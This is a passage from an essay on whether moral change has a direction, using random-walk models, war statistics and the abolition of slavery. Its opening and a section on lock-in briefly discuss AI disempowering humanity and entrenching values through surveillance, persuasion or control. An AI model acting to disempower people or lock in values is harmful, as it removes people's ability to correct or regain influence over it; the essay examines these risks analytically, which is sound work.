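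*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long interruption would leave people with some of their leverage, although these scenarios require only enough progress to replace most human work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment, and that disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

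Neglected groups have pushed back through strikes, mass protest and soldiers' refusal to obey, and AI would weaken these means most. People might keep others, such as part-ownership of the machines or courts that a government cannot ignore, but they would probably have to secure them while their work still matters. The poor families in Acemoglu and Robinson's account faced a similar problem. Because their threat was temporary, they had little reason to trust a promise of future generosity and needed a share of power that would outlast the threat.

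## A small pull within mostly random movement

Wide-reaching arguments and protests by neglected groups may give some causes a slight advantage, but wars, fashions and accidents also move moral opinion, in no particular direction. In the exchange under *Transitive Tolerance Means Intolerance*, the forum commenter compared the result to Brownian motion plus a small term. Brownian motion is a random walk made of very many tiny steps, like the path of a pollen grain knocked about by water molecules, and the small term is a steady push in one direction. This comparison lets us calculate how much history we would need to detect the push.

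### How long a small pull takes to show

Imagine a score for how well a country protects servants from their masters. Suppose that, on reflection, both masters and servants would want servants to have somewhat more protection, and that this raises the score by an average of m per decade. Everything else moves the score up or down at random, typically by s per decade.

After t decades, the pull has added m·t. The random changes partly cancel out, so their typical total, or standard deviation, is s·√t. Over 100 decades, the pull adds 100 times as much as in one decade, while the typical random movement is only 10 times as large. A pull too small to notice at first can therefore eventually exceed the random movement.

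By a common rule of thumb, a movement of two standard deviations is unlikely to be luck alone. The expected movement reaches that size when m·t = 2s·√t, which gives

t = (2s/m)².

If s = 1, this takes 16 decades (160 years) when m = 0.5 and 400 decades (4,000 years) when m = 0.1. The smaller pull seems closer to what the commenter had in mind. With that pull, the score would rise in only 54 per cent of decades and 62 per cent of centuries, so a historian who studied several centuries could easily miss it.

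Even 4,000 years is optimistic, because half of all histories with this pull would still show less than two standard deviations of movement. It would take 16,000 years, longer than people have farmed, for 98 per cent to pass that mark. More detailed records would show how large the random changes are, but they wouldn't help much in estimating the pull, because in this model the best estimate depends only on where the score began, where it ended and how much time passed.

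Biologists have the same difficulty with fossils. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, found that the average step is often easy to estimate unless it is small compared with the variation in the steps. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a paper on human evolution, describes how such a series looks like noise over short intervals and like a trend over long ones, which is the pattern the commenter expected in moral history.

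A historian needs fewer years of history when studying many issues at once. If 25 issues have the same pull and move independently, the random part of their average is a fifth as large as for one issue, and the 4,000 years fall to 160. But moral issues don't move independently, since a religious revival or a revolution can change opinion about servants, wives, heretics and animals all at once. If the random changes in any two issues have a correlation of 0.2, the 25 issues need about 930 years, and no number of issues would bring the time below 800. Adding countries is limited in the same way, because countries copy, convert and conquer one another.

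Random movement can also have momentum, meaning that it tends to continue in its current direction. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, proposed surveying the values of many cultures over centuries or millennia to look for a direction. One reader replied that a random walk with momentum will look like an arc, even though chance picked the direction. If each decade's random change has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the 4,000 years become 12,000. Schwitzgebel agreed, and had suggested comparing cultures partly for this reason, since momentum should carry some cultures one way and some the other.

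Momentum also weakens the test of counting how often moral judgements flip. A commenter under *Whither Moral Progress?* noted that another reason flips are rare might be that people try not to return to a position their society has rejected. Their judgements would then seldom reverse, even if they were moving mostly at random.

### Two centuries of wars

People often cite a decline in war as moral progress, and historians have counted wars more carefully than moral opinions. One of Yudkowsky's commenters pointed to the psychologist Steven Pinker's statistics on falling violence. Another replied that we would have drawn the opposite conclusion if the Cuban missile crisis had ended badly. A third saw a bias in that reply, because we know about more near misses in recent history than in earlier periods.

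*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested whether the relative peace since the Second World War could be luck. The data covered 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, and Clauset called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle. Large wars began about once every 6.2 years before 1940 and once every 12.8 years afterwards. He simulated histories in which the danger never changed, keeping the real starting dates but drawing the size of each war at random from the record. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1939. He estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last roughly another hundred years before it could be clearly distinguished from chance.

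The underlying danger may still have changed, but Clauset concluded that any change cannot have been dramatic. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, lists other studies that found possible turning points around 1950 and 1965. Clauset also warned that dividing deaths by world population nearly always produces a decline, because the population has grown so much. A person's risk of dying in battle can therefore fall even if wars remain as large and as frequent as ever.

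People have announced such trends too early in the past. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, quotes a nineteenth-century writer whose country had just had nearly forty years of peace. He concluded that wars had clearly been growing rarer, but the two world wars came later.

### A pull toward a target

A constant pull never stops. If it keeps raising the protection of servants, it will eventually pass anything that either masters or servants would want. The forum claim is about movement toward something, and that needs a different model:

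dX = k(V − X)dt + s·dW.

Here X is the society's score, V is the score people would want on reflection, and dX is the change in X over a very short time dt. The pull closes a fraction k of the remaining gap per decade, so it is strong when the society is far from V and disappears when the society reaches V. The last term, s·dW, is the random part.

Suppose k is 0.02 per decade and s is 1. A society 20 points below V is pulled toward it by 0.4 points per decade, and one 5 points below by 0.1. On average, the gap halves about every 350 years. But the society never settles at V, because random changes keep moving it away. In the long run it scatters around V with a standard deviation of s/√(2k), which is 1/√0.04 = 5 points. It will be within one point of what people would want only about 16 per cent of the time.

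Under a constant pull, every society should drift in the same direction, whereas under a pull toward a target V, societies above V should come down, those below it should rise, and those already near it should show no trend. Two centuries without a trend could therefore mean that the pull is weak or that the society is already near V.

Schwitzgebel suggested looking for values of this "magnetic" kind. If the best score for racial equality on a scale from −1 to +1 were +0.8, cultures near it should seldom stray for long, and a culture at −0.6 should climb toward it with some setbacks. Under a random walk, no value should be hard to leave. However, finding a magnetic value would not explain why cultures move toward it. Societies might converge on whatever makes them rich or powerful, or on what their strongest neighbour does. Schwitzgebel noted that capitalist dominance, for example, could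 produce a long-term trend that has nothing to do with morality.

### When people's wants change too

So far V has been fixed, but it represents what the people alive at the time would want on reflection, and that changes. Under weak extrapolation, each generation has its own V.

If V moves steadily, the society follows at a distance. X keeps pace with V only when the gap is large enough for k(V − X) to equal V's speed, so the gap is that speed divided by k. If V rises by 0.1 points per decade and k is 0.02, the society stays about 5 points behind indefinitely. Its institutions may keep improving without getting any closer to what its members would want on reflection.

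V may also wander at random. Each generation would then move toward what it would want on reflection, but the whole path would have no direction. If V's random changes are as large as those in the society's score, V will typically have moved 10 points up or down after a thousand years, and the society will have followed it. This is compatible with the modest reading of the forum claim, on which only the direction of each step matters, but it is a disappointing kind of progress. Historians could in principle detect it, because if moral targets wander independently, societies that have been apart for longer should differ more. *Fluctuating selection*, a paper on biological adaptation, mentions a model with a randomly wandering target that failed to fit one set of data, mainly because it predicted that differences would grow substantially over time.

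More troublingly, people may come to want what they already have. Suppose a society starts at 0 and its members would want 10 on reflection. The society closes 2 per cent of the gap per decade, but people's wants move toward the status quo three times as fast. The two meet at 2.5, after wants have moved 7.5 points and the society 2.5. A historian who measured only the gap would see it close four times as fast as if wants had stayed fixed, and might call this rapid progress, even though most of the change was servants getting used to being badly treated.

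A similar problem affects theories that define what is right as whatever people eventually converge on. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned draft, notes an odd result of such theories. If people can bring about agreement on either of two moralities, whichever they choose becomes right because they chose it.

### Why the past seems to approach the present

Like the coin-tossing walker, a society whose values wander at random seems to have been heading for its present position all along. If T is the present, random changes over the T − t decades since an earlier time t separate the society's score then from its score today. The expected squared distance between the two is

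s²(T − t).

The typical distance is the square root of this, which falls faster and faster as t approaches T. The imaginary progress therefore also seems to speed up toward the present.

Measuring many values at once makes the illusion of progress stronger. A single score may happen to pass today's level early and then move away again. With 26 independent values, as in Schwitzgebel's example, such accidents largely cancel out, and the total squared distance from today's values falls much more smoothly.

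Real moral decline would also look like progress. If a constant pull m had made a society crueller every decade, the expected squared distance to the present would be s²(T − t) + m²(T − t)², which also falls to zero as t approaches T. The society's cruel descendants would see their ancestors' values gradually approaching their own, because judging the past by present values shows progress whatever happened.

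In *"Moral Progress" vs. the Simple Passage of Time*, Karnofsky answered readers who said that calling the acceptance of homosexuality progress was circular, because it judged the past by today's standards. He replied that he counted a change as progress only if the person judging it considers it an improvement, perhaps because it brings people closer to objective truth or results from better knowledge and reasoning. He doubted that morality is objective, but still cared what he would think of his present choices after learning and reflecting more.

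This defends the idea of progress but gives no reason to expect any. One commenter agreed that people can often trust their own later judgement, but saw no similar reason to trust a future society's. The commenter imagined that moral ideas spread for several reasons, such as sounding good, solving practical problems, making people happier and encouraging them to have children. If wealth made practical problems less pressing, ideas that merely sound good would spread more. Karnofsky replied that he had not claimed today's society was better overall, or that anyone should defer to future people. The commenter then distinguished whether a change was good from whether the process behind it can be trusted to produce more good changes.

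The target model shows why the second question matters. Suppose a society stands at 0, its members would want 10 on reflection, and the position that sounds best is 30. A pull toward what sounds best would improve the society at every step from 0 to 10, but would then carry it past 10. Someone who lived during the first stretch could easily mistake this pull for one toward what people would want on reflection.

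### Standards that escape the illusion

The illusion disappears if the standard doesn't depend on the ending. Suppose somebody writes down a standard V at the start, when the society's score is X₀, and nobody changes it. After t decades of random movement, the expected squared distance from the standard is (X₀ − V)² + s²t, which grows with time. A society that starts 10 points away will typically be about 14 points away after a thousand years. Because random movement tends to carry a society away from a standard fixed in advance, movement toward one is evidence of direction.

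It is too late to set a standard for 1650 in advance, though documents from the time may supply one. For current disputes, researchers can publish predictions before the data arrive, as Strimling and colleagues did.

Some of Yudkowsky's commenters looked for standards of moral progress that do not favour the present. One suggested counting the circular preferences in people's moral views, where someone ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. This test doesn't assume which values are right. But people can break a circle by reversing any one of its rankings, so their views could become more consistent while still changing at random.

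Others suggested that the circle of beings people treat morally has widened. Somebody objected with a link to an argument against this trend, and someone replied that gods and the dead, who had dropped out of the circle, do not exist. On that view, people now give moral standing to more of the beings that do exist. The defence works better for gods than for the dead, who once had wishes about their graves and property that their descendants may now ignore.

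Another commenter proposed that a later morality is progress over an earlier one if people from both periods would agree, after hearing the arguments, that it is better. This is close to weak extrapolation, except that it also requires the later people to agree. The cruel descendants' morality fails this test because their ancestors would not agree.

One commenter suggested that someone from today would be horrified by serfdom and torture in the Middle Ages. A medieval visitor to the present, in contrast, would be bewildered but perhaps not horrified to find that society survives without them, because people had often defended these practices as necessary to prevent chaos. Historians can look in old documents for this difference between "this is horrible" and "we need this". People who defend a practice as necessary rely on a factual belief, which evidence can undermine. But the commenter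 chose cases that suit the argument. A medieval bishop would probably have been horrified by open atheism, and evidence that society still functioned would not have reassured him.

### Small advantages in a network

Another participant in the original exchange compared moral change to a phase transition, such as water freezing, to explain how a small difference might matter when pressure and coercion dominate. Ice starts as tiny crystals, most of which melt again, but under the right conditions one grows until all the water has frozen. Similarly, small groups keep forming around new moralities in a network of people linked by their relationships. Social pressure mostly decides what happens at each link, but if a new morality's quality gives it even a slight advantage, that can determine which groups eventually take over the whole network.

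A small pull can greatly change a new morality's chance of spreading. In a simple model, one person in a town of 1,000 adopts a new morality, and the number of followers then rises or falls by one at a time until everyone or nobody holds it. If gains and losses are equally likely, the new morality has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning over the town. If 50.25 per cent of the changes are gains, its chance rises to about 1 in 100. With an equally small disadvantage, it falls to about 1 in 2 million. Someone who watched only a few dozen changes could not tell these three cases apart.

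The advantage matters much less in a small community. In a village of 100, it raises the chance of success only from 1 per cent to 1.6 per cent. If moral history resembles this model, small differences in quality would have had little effect in scattered villages and more effect in large, connected societies. That would fit a trend that appears mainly in recent centuries.

Even in the town, most better moralities still fail to take over. If new moralities with no advantage appear ten times as often as those with the tiny advantage, each kind will make up about half of those that do take over. The mathematics is the same for any advantage, so a morality that makes its followers more certain or more willing to punish dissenters could spread in the same way. Showing that better moralities are the ones with the advantage therefore requires separate evidence.

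The participant who proposed the comparison also expected a morality to spread by different means as it grew. A small group benefits from winning over well-connected people, and reasoning may play a larger part at that stage. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, seemed to be at that stage, but the participant expected it to become more coercive if it became dominant.

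### States that a society cannot leave

The commenter who started the exchange accepted the network comparison and raised three concerns about it. The network might settle into a very stable morality that is wrong or far from the best. People might do terrible and irreversible things before it settles. Or the random effects might overwhelm the directional ones, so that the society keeps passing through moralities far from the best.

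The commenter thought endless wandering was the least likely of these, because a wandering society would eventually enter a very stable state. In the mathematics of random walks, a state is absorbing if the walk can enter it but never leave, as with lock-in. The commenter thought AI could make lock-in possible through surveillance, persuasion or direct control over which values survive.

Lock-in limits the time available for a small pull to work. If the chance of lock-in is 1 per cent per decade, half of all societies would be locked in within about 690 years, and 98 per cent within the 4,000 years that a pull of 0.1 takes to become noticeable. After 690 years, such a pull gives a society about an 80 per cent chance of being better off than when it started. Lock-in at that point would preserve a little progress in most cases and make a loss permanent in the rest.

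The odds are worse if bad moralities are more likely to become locked in. The commenter thought they would be, because good ideas tend to leave people uncertain and so reluctant to fix their values permanently. Suppose a society moves back and forth between good and bad moralities, and the pull of reflection keeps it in good ones 70 per cent of the time, a pattern that could be visible in the historical record. If the chance of lock-in is 0.5 per cent per decade under a good morality and 3 per cent under a bad one, the society will still end up locked into a bad one about 72 per cent of the time.

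Irreversible acts are a danger even if a society is certain to reach a good morality eventually. The commenter's example was the power to create astronomical numbers of minds, which people might use in ways that later look like atrocities. With k at 0.02, the gap between a society's morality and what its members would want on reflection halves in about 350 years. If the society's power to do harm doubles every 35 years, that power grows about a thousandfold over the same period. The society can then do far more damage than its ancestors could, despite having half their moral error, and later moral improvement won't undo that damage.

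Some researchers think a milder form of lock-in has already begun. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines lock-in more loosely, as a state in which certain ideas, values or beliefs become dominant and persistent. Language models are trained on what people write, repeat the beliefs in it to users, and are then trained on text those users wrote under the models' influence. The researchers suspect that this loop will reduce the variety of opinion and could eventually entrench false beliefs. They found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT versions, which fits the hypothesis but falls far short of showing that beliefs can no longer change.

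In the network model, random variation supplies the new moralities. If people stopped producing them, a better morality's slight advantage would make no difference, because there would be nothing new to spread. Less variety would therefore not necessarily help, even though a small pull is easier to see when there is less random movement.

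## The abolition of slavery as a test

Historians have studied the abolition of slavery more closely than almost any other moral change. A case this well documented can show whether the two sides' wants overlapped, how the winners won, and whether the same methods would have worked as well for the losers. No single case can measure a pull toward what people would want on reflection if that pull is too small to see even over several centuries. Abolition is also a favorable case for the idea of moral progress, because people choose it knowing that it succeeded.

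### The main events

European traders shipped about twelve million Africans across the Atlantic between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries. According to Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, 10 to 15 per cent of them died on the voyage. In 1791, enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, rose against their owners. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon set out to restore it in 1802. The former slaves of Saint-Domingue defeated his army and founded Haiti in 1804.

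Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807. An act of 1833 ended slavery in most of its colonies, though not in the territories of the East India Company. The act freed about 800,000 people, but most had to keep working for their old owners as "apprentices" until 1838. In the United States, the Civil War of 1861 to 1865 ended slavery for about four million people. Brazil was the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, in 1888. Saudi Arabia abolished it in 1962 and Mauritania in 1981.

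### Cohen's argument

In *The arc of the moral universe*, Cohen (1997) argued that the injustice of slavery helps to explain why it ended. The title comes from a saying that Martin Luther King made famous and that goes back to the American minister Theodore Parker. Parker campaigned against slavery for years and died before the Thirteenth Amendment banned it (History News Network).

The argument begins with slaves' interests in material well-being, autonomy and dignity. Slavery conflicts with all three, because it leaves slaves with very little power to protect them. Cohen thought this conflict makes slavery unjust, since nobody could expect slaves to accept it in a free, reasonable and informed agreement. The conflict also makes slavery hard to maintain. Slaves resist, so owners have to pay for overseers and patrols, and in a war the slaves may join the enemy. Other people recognise that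 slavery is unjust and campaign against it. The facts that made slavery unjust therefore helped end it.

Cohen's argument is close to the forum commenter's claim. His test of justice is a kind of agreement on reflection, and both of the causes he cites worked against slavery because of what it did to people. An arrangement that the workers would have accepted would have provoked less resistance and less moral opposition.

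Slaves in ancient Athens had the same basic interests as slaves in the eighteenth century, but slavery lasted for more than two thousand years after them. Since the injustice was always there, it can't explain why a mass movement against slavery appeared in the 1780s. At most, it explains why slavery was more likely than free labour to collapse once something else had changed.

The philosopher Michael Blake doubted that injustice explains even that much. In a review of Cohen's book *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, he argued that people are very good at convincing themselves that an unjust institution is just. He considered American economic inequality unjust, yet many of the people it harms vote to keep it. If injustice affects an institution's survival so little, we can infer almost nothing from it about how long the institution will last.

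A historian might explain abolition by saying that slaves resisted and that many other people came to believe slavery was unjust. Philosophers also disagree about whether adding that slavery really was unjust would explain anything more. Leiter (2007) argued in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations* that we have no reason to include moral facts in the best causal explanation of our experience.

One answer is that "unjust" describes a general feature. We explain why a square peg won't fit into a round hole by its shape and not the position of every atom, because any square peg of that size would get stuck. Similarly, "unjust" may describe what plantation slavery had in common with serfdom and debt bondage. If such systems break down more often than systems their members would accept on reflection, then calling them unjust is informative about all of them.

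The shorter explanation also fits both sides too easily. Slaveholders sincerely believed emancipation was theft and resisted it, and hundreds of thousands of Southerners fought to prevent it. To explain why one side's resistance counted for more, a historian has to mention what slavery did to the slaves, but can do so without using the word "unjust". As with Lonnie and his glass of milk, the causes are the facts behind the verdict. That is enough for the historical and causal theses, which don't require moral facts to affect people directly.

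### Anderson on contention

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson puts more weight on what slaves and abolitionists did than on what anyone could have worked out alone. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she describes morality as the rules that people can all accept living under. Whether people can accept a rule is partly a question of fact, which philosophers are badly placed to answer by thought alone. Powerful people have the most time to think about morality and are the most able to impose their conclusions, so she expects those conclusions to favour them.

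Her remedy is contention, meaning complaining about a rule, demanding that it change, and disrupting its ordinary operation. She compares this to blinding in a drug trial, which makes the result more reliable but does not guarantee that it is true. Slaves contended by running away, breaking tools, walking off the plantation without a pass and publishing accounts of their lives. Abolitionists organised petitions and boycotted sugar.

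Solitary reflection often failed to turn people against slavery. Universities had taught students about the legitimacy of slavery since the sixteenth century, but *Slavery's absence from histories of moral and political philosophy* describes the treatment in the main textbooks as deeply conservative even for its time. John Newton, the author of "Amazing Grace", was a devout Christian and a slave-ship captain. He left the sea in 1754 and published his pamphlet against the trade in 1788. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he came to look back on the trade with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it.

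Anderson's main example is the French philosopher Condorcet. He thought slavery violated people's rights, but he proposed to end it over decades because he feared economic collapse and the ruin of the slaveholders. He wanted women, however, to have equal rights immediately. Anderson attributes the difference to racial bias. Anderson may be right, but Condorcet also thought sudden emancipation would do far more harm than votes for women, so the comparison alone does not prove bias.

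Anderson's evidence about escapes is stronger. Slaveholders claimed that their slaves lived better than Northern factory workers, who could lose their jobs in a recession. She replies that slaves steadily fled north, while free workers did not go south in any numbers asking to become slaves. (A few free black people petitioned for enslavement in the 1850s, mostly because new laws would otherwise have forced them to leave their families.) Slaveholders could hire writers as good as the abolitionists', but they could not produce thousands of volunteers for slavery. Escape was therefore a strictly asymmetric means, because it worked as evidence only for the side that described slavery truthfully.

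Mass protest is less reliable evidence. Anderson argues that when hundreds of thousands of people organise to reject a practice, this strongly suggests that not everyone can accept it. By that reasoning, the large crowds that attacked abolitionists in Northern cities in the 1830s would count as evidence against abolition. Her answer is that protest by people with little power corrects a bias, because the powerful can ignore their experience.

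Reflection influenced people who owned no slaves more than Anderson's account suggests. In 1785, Thomas Clarkson entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He read about the slave trade to win the prize, and after winning it he could not stop thinking about what he had read. Two years later he helped found the London committee that led the campaign against the trade.

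Slave owners found it harder to act on an antislavery argument. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) describes William Henry Brisbane, a South Carolina slaveholder who was shaken by such an argument and then silenced by his neighbours. He eventually moved to Ohio and freed people he had owned. So the movement's vanguard chose its cause partly by thinking about it, while other people listened mainly because of contention.

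### What slaveholders got wrong

Many defences of slavery rested on claims of fact, such as that slaves were content or that Africans were naturally unfit for freedom. *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* (2024) examines the usual reply to the second claim, that any apparent unfitness was an effect of slavery. If the law forbids a man to learn to read, for example, he will be illiterate whatever his abilities.

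Some slaveholders admitted that their defense of slavery depended on these claims. When the Confederacy considered arming slaves near the end of the Civil War, Howell Cobb, a Confederate general, protested that if slaves made good soldiers, "our whole theory of slavery is wrong". By then about 180,000 black soldiers had served in the Union army.

Slaveholders also predicted that freed slaves would massacre their former owners. No massacre followed emancipation in the British colonies. But owners were partly right about the economics. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) reports that British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the thirty-five years after Britain banned the slave trade, while rival slave economies more than tripled theirs. An American planter who studied Jamaica in 1845 could have learned that emancipation would reduce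 his income without endangering his family.

Weak extrapolation would therefore have removed some of the best-known defences of slavery, but not the owners' financial interest in it. It might also have left the religious defence intact, since the Bible contains rules for keeping slaves and an evening's conversation would not have changed how a planter read it.

It is also unclear how many slaveholders believed their own claims in the way the magistrate believed in witches. A master who said his slaves were content, but advertised a reward for a runaway, knew that at least one of them was not. If he kept repeating the claim because it suited him, correcting it would only have led him to look for another. Thomas Jefferson acknowledged in writing that slavery was unjust, yet he owned more than six hundred people during his life and freed only a handful.

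### Informed but still self-interested

A planter in 1860 who knew every relevant fact about slavery but cared only about himself and his family would probably have kept his slaves. The four million slaves in the United States were worth roughly $3 billion to their owners, or about $750 each. At that average, fifty slaves were worth around $37,500, at a time when many labourers earned about a dollar a day.

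In 1862, Abraham Lincoln offered federal money to the slave states that had stayed in the Union if they would free their slaves gradually. He had in mind about $400 for each slave. Most of these states' congressmen refused, and by the end of 1865 the owners had lost all their slaves, almost always without payment. Even a completely selfish owner would have taken the $400 if he had known how the war would end.

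A planter who foresaw the Confederacy's defeat would have accepted abolition to cut his losses. But he would have learned about the other side's strength, as Catholics and Protestants did from thirty years of fighting. If he had foreseen a Confederate victory instead, he would have had reason to refuse.

British slaveholders got better terms. The act of 1833 paid them £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending, and paid the slaves nothing. Because the owners were accepting a bargain, we can't infer from their acceptance what they would have wanted on reflection, as with Harold and the school board.

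The overlap looks much larger if it includes everyone slavery affected. In 1860, about a third of the people in the American slave states were slaves, and most white families there owned none. Slaves wanted freedom with little or no extrapolation. Many poor white farmers supported slavery partly because they feared competition from freed workers or wanted to keep someone below them. Better information might have eased the fear but not the wish for status. To say that most people in the South would have wanted abolition on reflection, a defender of the forum claim therefore has to count the slaves as players and assume that many poorer whites would have changed their minds.

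### Whether slavery was already dying

If slavery was about to end for economic reasons, we can learn little from its end about reflection or protest. The historian Eric Williams made the classic case for an economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery had helped pay for Britain's industrial revolution, and that Britain turned against slavery once the West Indian colonies were in decline and no longer suited British capitalism. The New York Review of Books describes one issue in the debate as whether moral convictions could sometimes, in Mill's phrase, take precedence over material interests.

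In *Econocide* (1977), the historian Seymour Drescher replied that Britain abolished the slave trade while it was thriving. Figures that Kaufmann and Pape take from him and others support this. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent between 1803 and 1807. Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15 per cent by 1850, but most of the decline that Williams described came after abolition.

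Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867 and led to about 5,000 British deaths. They call the campaign the most expensive international moral action in modern history. For comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of their income in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996.

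The naval, diplomatic and legal effort accounts for only 0.05 per cent a year of the headline figure. Adding the compensation to slaveholders and the lost customs revenue brings the total to 0.22 per cent, almost the same as modern aid. Most of the rest is the estimated business that British merchants, shippers and exporters would have done if Britain had kept trading in slaves, which nobody can observe directly. In 1807 Parliament expected other countries to follow quickly, so it did not knowingly accept sixty years of these costs.

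Britain kept up its patrols against the slave trade even though they led to disputes with France and the United States and some politicians tried to end them because of the expense. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the economists Gwee and Tan studied the votes in Parliament and found that ideology best explained support for the patrols. That counts against the claim in the forum essay *Value evolution* that people adopt moral advances only once they benefit those in power.

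However, people can oppose slavery for moral reasons other than concern for the slaves. Kaufmann and Pape found that British abolitionists cared less about humanity in general than about rooting out corruption in their own society, and saw the slave trade as one of its sins. They often succeeded because a mainstream party needed their votes, an arrangement that Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll". A disciplined bloc can use that method for any cause, including a bad one.

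Economic growth could also have helped abolition without making slavery unprofitable. Manufacturing towns such as Manchester had many people with money, newspapers and experience of organising. Most of them owned no slaves, so they had less to lose by listening to the case against slavery. But Manchester's mills depended on slave-grown cotton, so the town also had an economic interest in slavery.

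### Petitions, revolts and armies

About two-thirds of the roughly six million people freed by the emancipations in Haiti, the British colonies, the United States and Brazil gained their freedom through the American Civil War. By this count, armies ended most slavery in the Americas, though argument, revolt and war depended closely on one another.

Britain is the best example of argument turning people against the slave trade. In 1792, about 390,000 people signed petitions against it, and very few petitions defended it. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes large numbers of pamphlets, poems and sermons, and a sugar boycott that crossed social and religious lines. The West Indian planters had money and friends in Parliament, but they could not gather this much public support. Most signatories had never met a slave and had little to gain from ending the trade.

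Even so, petitions were not enough. A backlash against the French Revolution stalled the movement in the 1790s. In 1831, as many as 60,000 slaves revolted in Jamaica, and the colony put the revolt down with hundreds of executions. The revolt persuaded many people in Britain that slavery could continue only through more bloodshed. The electoral reform of 1832 then removed many of the planters' allies from Parliament, and the next Parliament abolished slavery. It is hard to say which of these causes mattered most, because each made the others more effective.

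Revolt could also set abolition back. News of the revolt in Saint-Domingue frightened slaveholders elsewhere and gave them a new argument against emancipation. But half a million people in Saint-Domingue would probably have remained enslaved if they had waited for French opinion to change, since Napoleon restored slavery wherever his soldiers could enforce it.

In the United States, argument over slavery helped to start a war but could not settle it. Decades of campaigning created a party opposed to the spread of slavery, and its candidate, Lincoln, won the presidency with less than 40 per cent of the vote. The South seceded, and it lost the war mainly because the North had more people, factories and railways, which would have helped the North in almost any war.

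Slavery also weakened the Confederacy, as Cohen's argument would predict. Hundreds of thousands of slaves escaped to Union lines, and many of them worked or fought for the Union. The Confederacy agreed to enlist slaves only in March 1865, a few weeks before it surrendered. So the war was not a purely symmetric contest, but slavery does not always weaken a state at war. Rome conquered the Mediterranean while holding a large slave population, and several Islamic states relied on slave soldiers.

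### Whether abolition could have failed

The historian Christopher Leslie Brown thinks the British abolition movement might easily not have happened. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he traces it to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath. Many British people had disliked slavery before then but had done nothing about it. During the war, Britons and Americans accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty, and campaigning against the slave trade became a way to prove one's virtue. The Revolution 250 Podcast's *Moral Capital*, named after Brown's book, summarises this as an attempt to restore the nation's moral capital. Brown suggests that if Britain had kept its American colonies, the movement might have come later or taken a different form.

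In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill used Brown's work to argue that abolition was contingent and that a modern world with widespread legal slavery was a real possibility. Brown told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that none of the arguments for inevitability convinced him. Slavery had existed in most societies for thousands of years. The Dutch were rich, urban and fairly tolerant, but they produced no large abolitionist movement and kept slavery in Suriname until 1863.

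One reply is that several places turned against slavery at about the same time. Vermont banned it for adults in 1777, Pennsylvania began gradual abolition in 1780, and Denmark announced in 1792 that it would end its slave trade. But these events were not independent, because Quakers on both sides of the Atlantic wrote to one another and reformers in different countries read the same pamphlets.

A better reply is that abolition could be contingent in the short run and likely in the long run. Suppose that, from the 1780s onwards, a successful movement had a 20 per cent chance of starting in each half-century. It would probably not have started in Britain when it did, but the chance of one starting within five hundred years would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent.

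That reply works only if something had changed by the 1780s. If the chance had been 20 per cent in each half-century of the previous two thousand years, the odds against seeing no successful movement would be about 7,500 to 1. Something must have raised the chance, and candidates include printing, religious dissent, representative government and the growth of towns. If these changes were lasting, abolition had become likely, though it still depended on earlier luck if the changes themselves came about by chance.

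The spread of abolition after 1807 is weaker evidence of inevitability than it appears. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the slave trade, often through bribery or force. Brazil enforced its ban in 1850 after the Royal Navy had attacked slave ships in Brazilian waters. Martinez likewise concludes in *Slave Trade on Trial* that the trade ended because people deliberately stopped it. Many countries may therefore have abolished slavery because one powerful country, Britain, changed its mind.

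### Slavery under other names

Abolition did not always last. Napoleon's soldiers re-enslaved people in Guadeloupe who had been free for eight years, and France did not abolish slavery there again until 1848.

After the American Civil War, federal troops in the South protected the former slaves' right to vote, and black men won seats in Congress. This period, known as Reconstruction, ended in 1877 when the last troops protecting Republican state governments withdrew. Southern states then imposed segregation and found ways to stop black citizens from voting. In Louisiana, the number of registered black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. The Thirteenth Amendment allows forced labour as a punishment for crime, and states arrested black men for offences such as vagrancy and leased them to mines and plantations.

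Blake uses this reversal against Cohen. He argues that an institution can disappear in name while many of its worst features return, so we may learn little about how people live from the date of a legal ban. This is a fair warning for anyone who writes history by counting laws. But abolition changed more than the name. Owners could no longer sell a child away from its mother, and black literacy rose from about 20 per cent in 1870 to about 70 per cent in 1910.

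The reversal fits Railton's expectation that gains will be fragile where one group can hurt another at little risk. Former slaves kept some of what they had won but lost most of what depended on federal soldiers. Northern voters, who had supported Reconstruction partly out of anger at the South, grew tired of paying for it. Most white Americans had evidently agreed to end slavery without agreeing on why it was wrong. If most of them had come to believe in racial equality, the gains could have survived the withdrawal of the troops.

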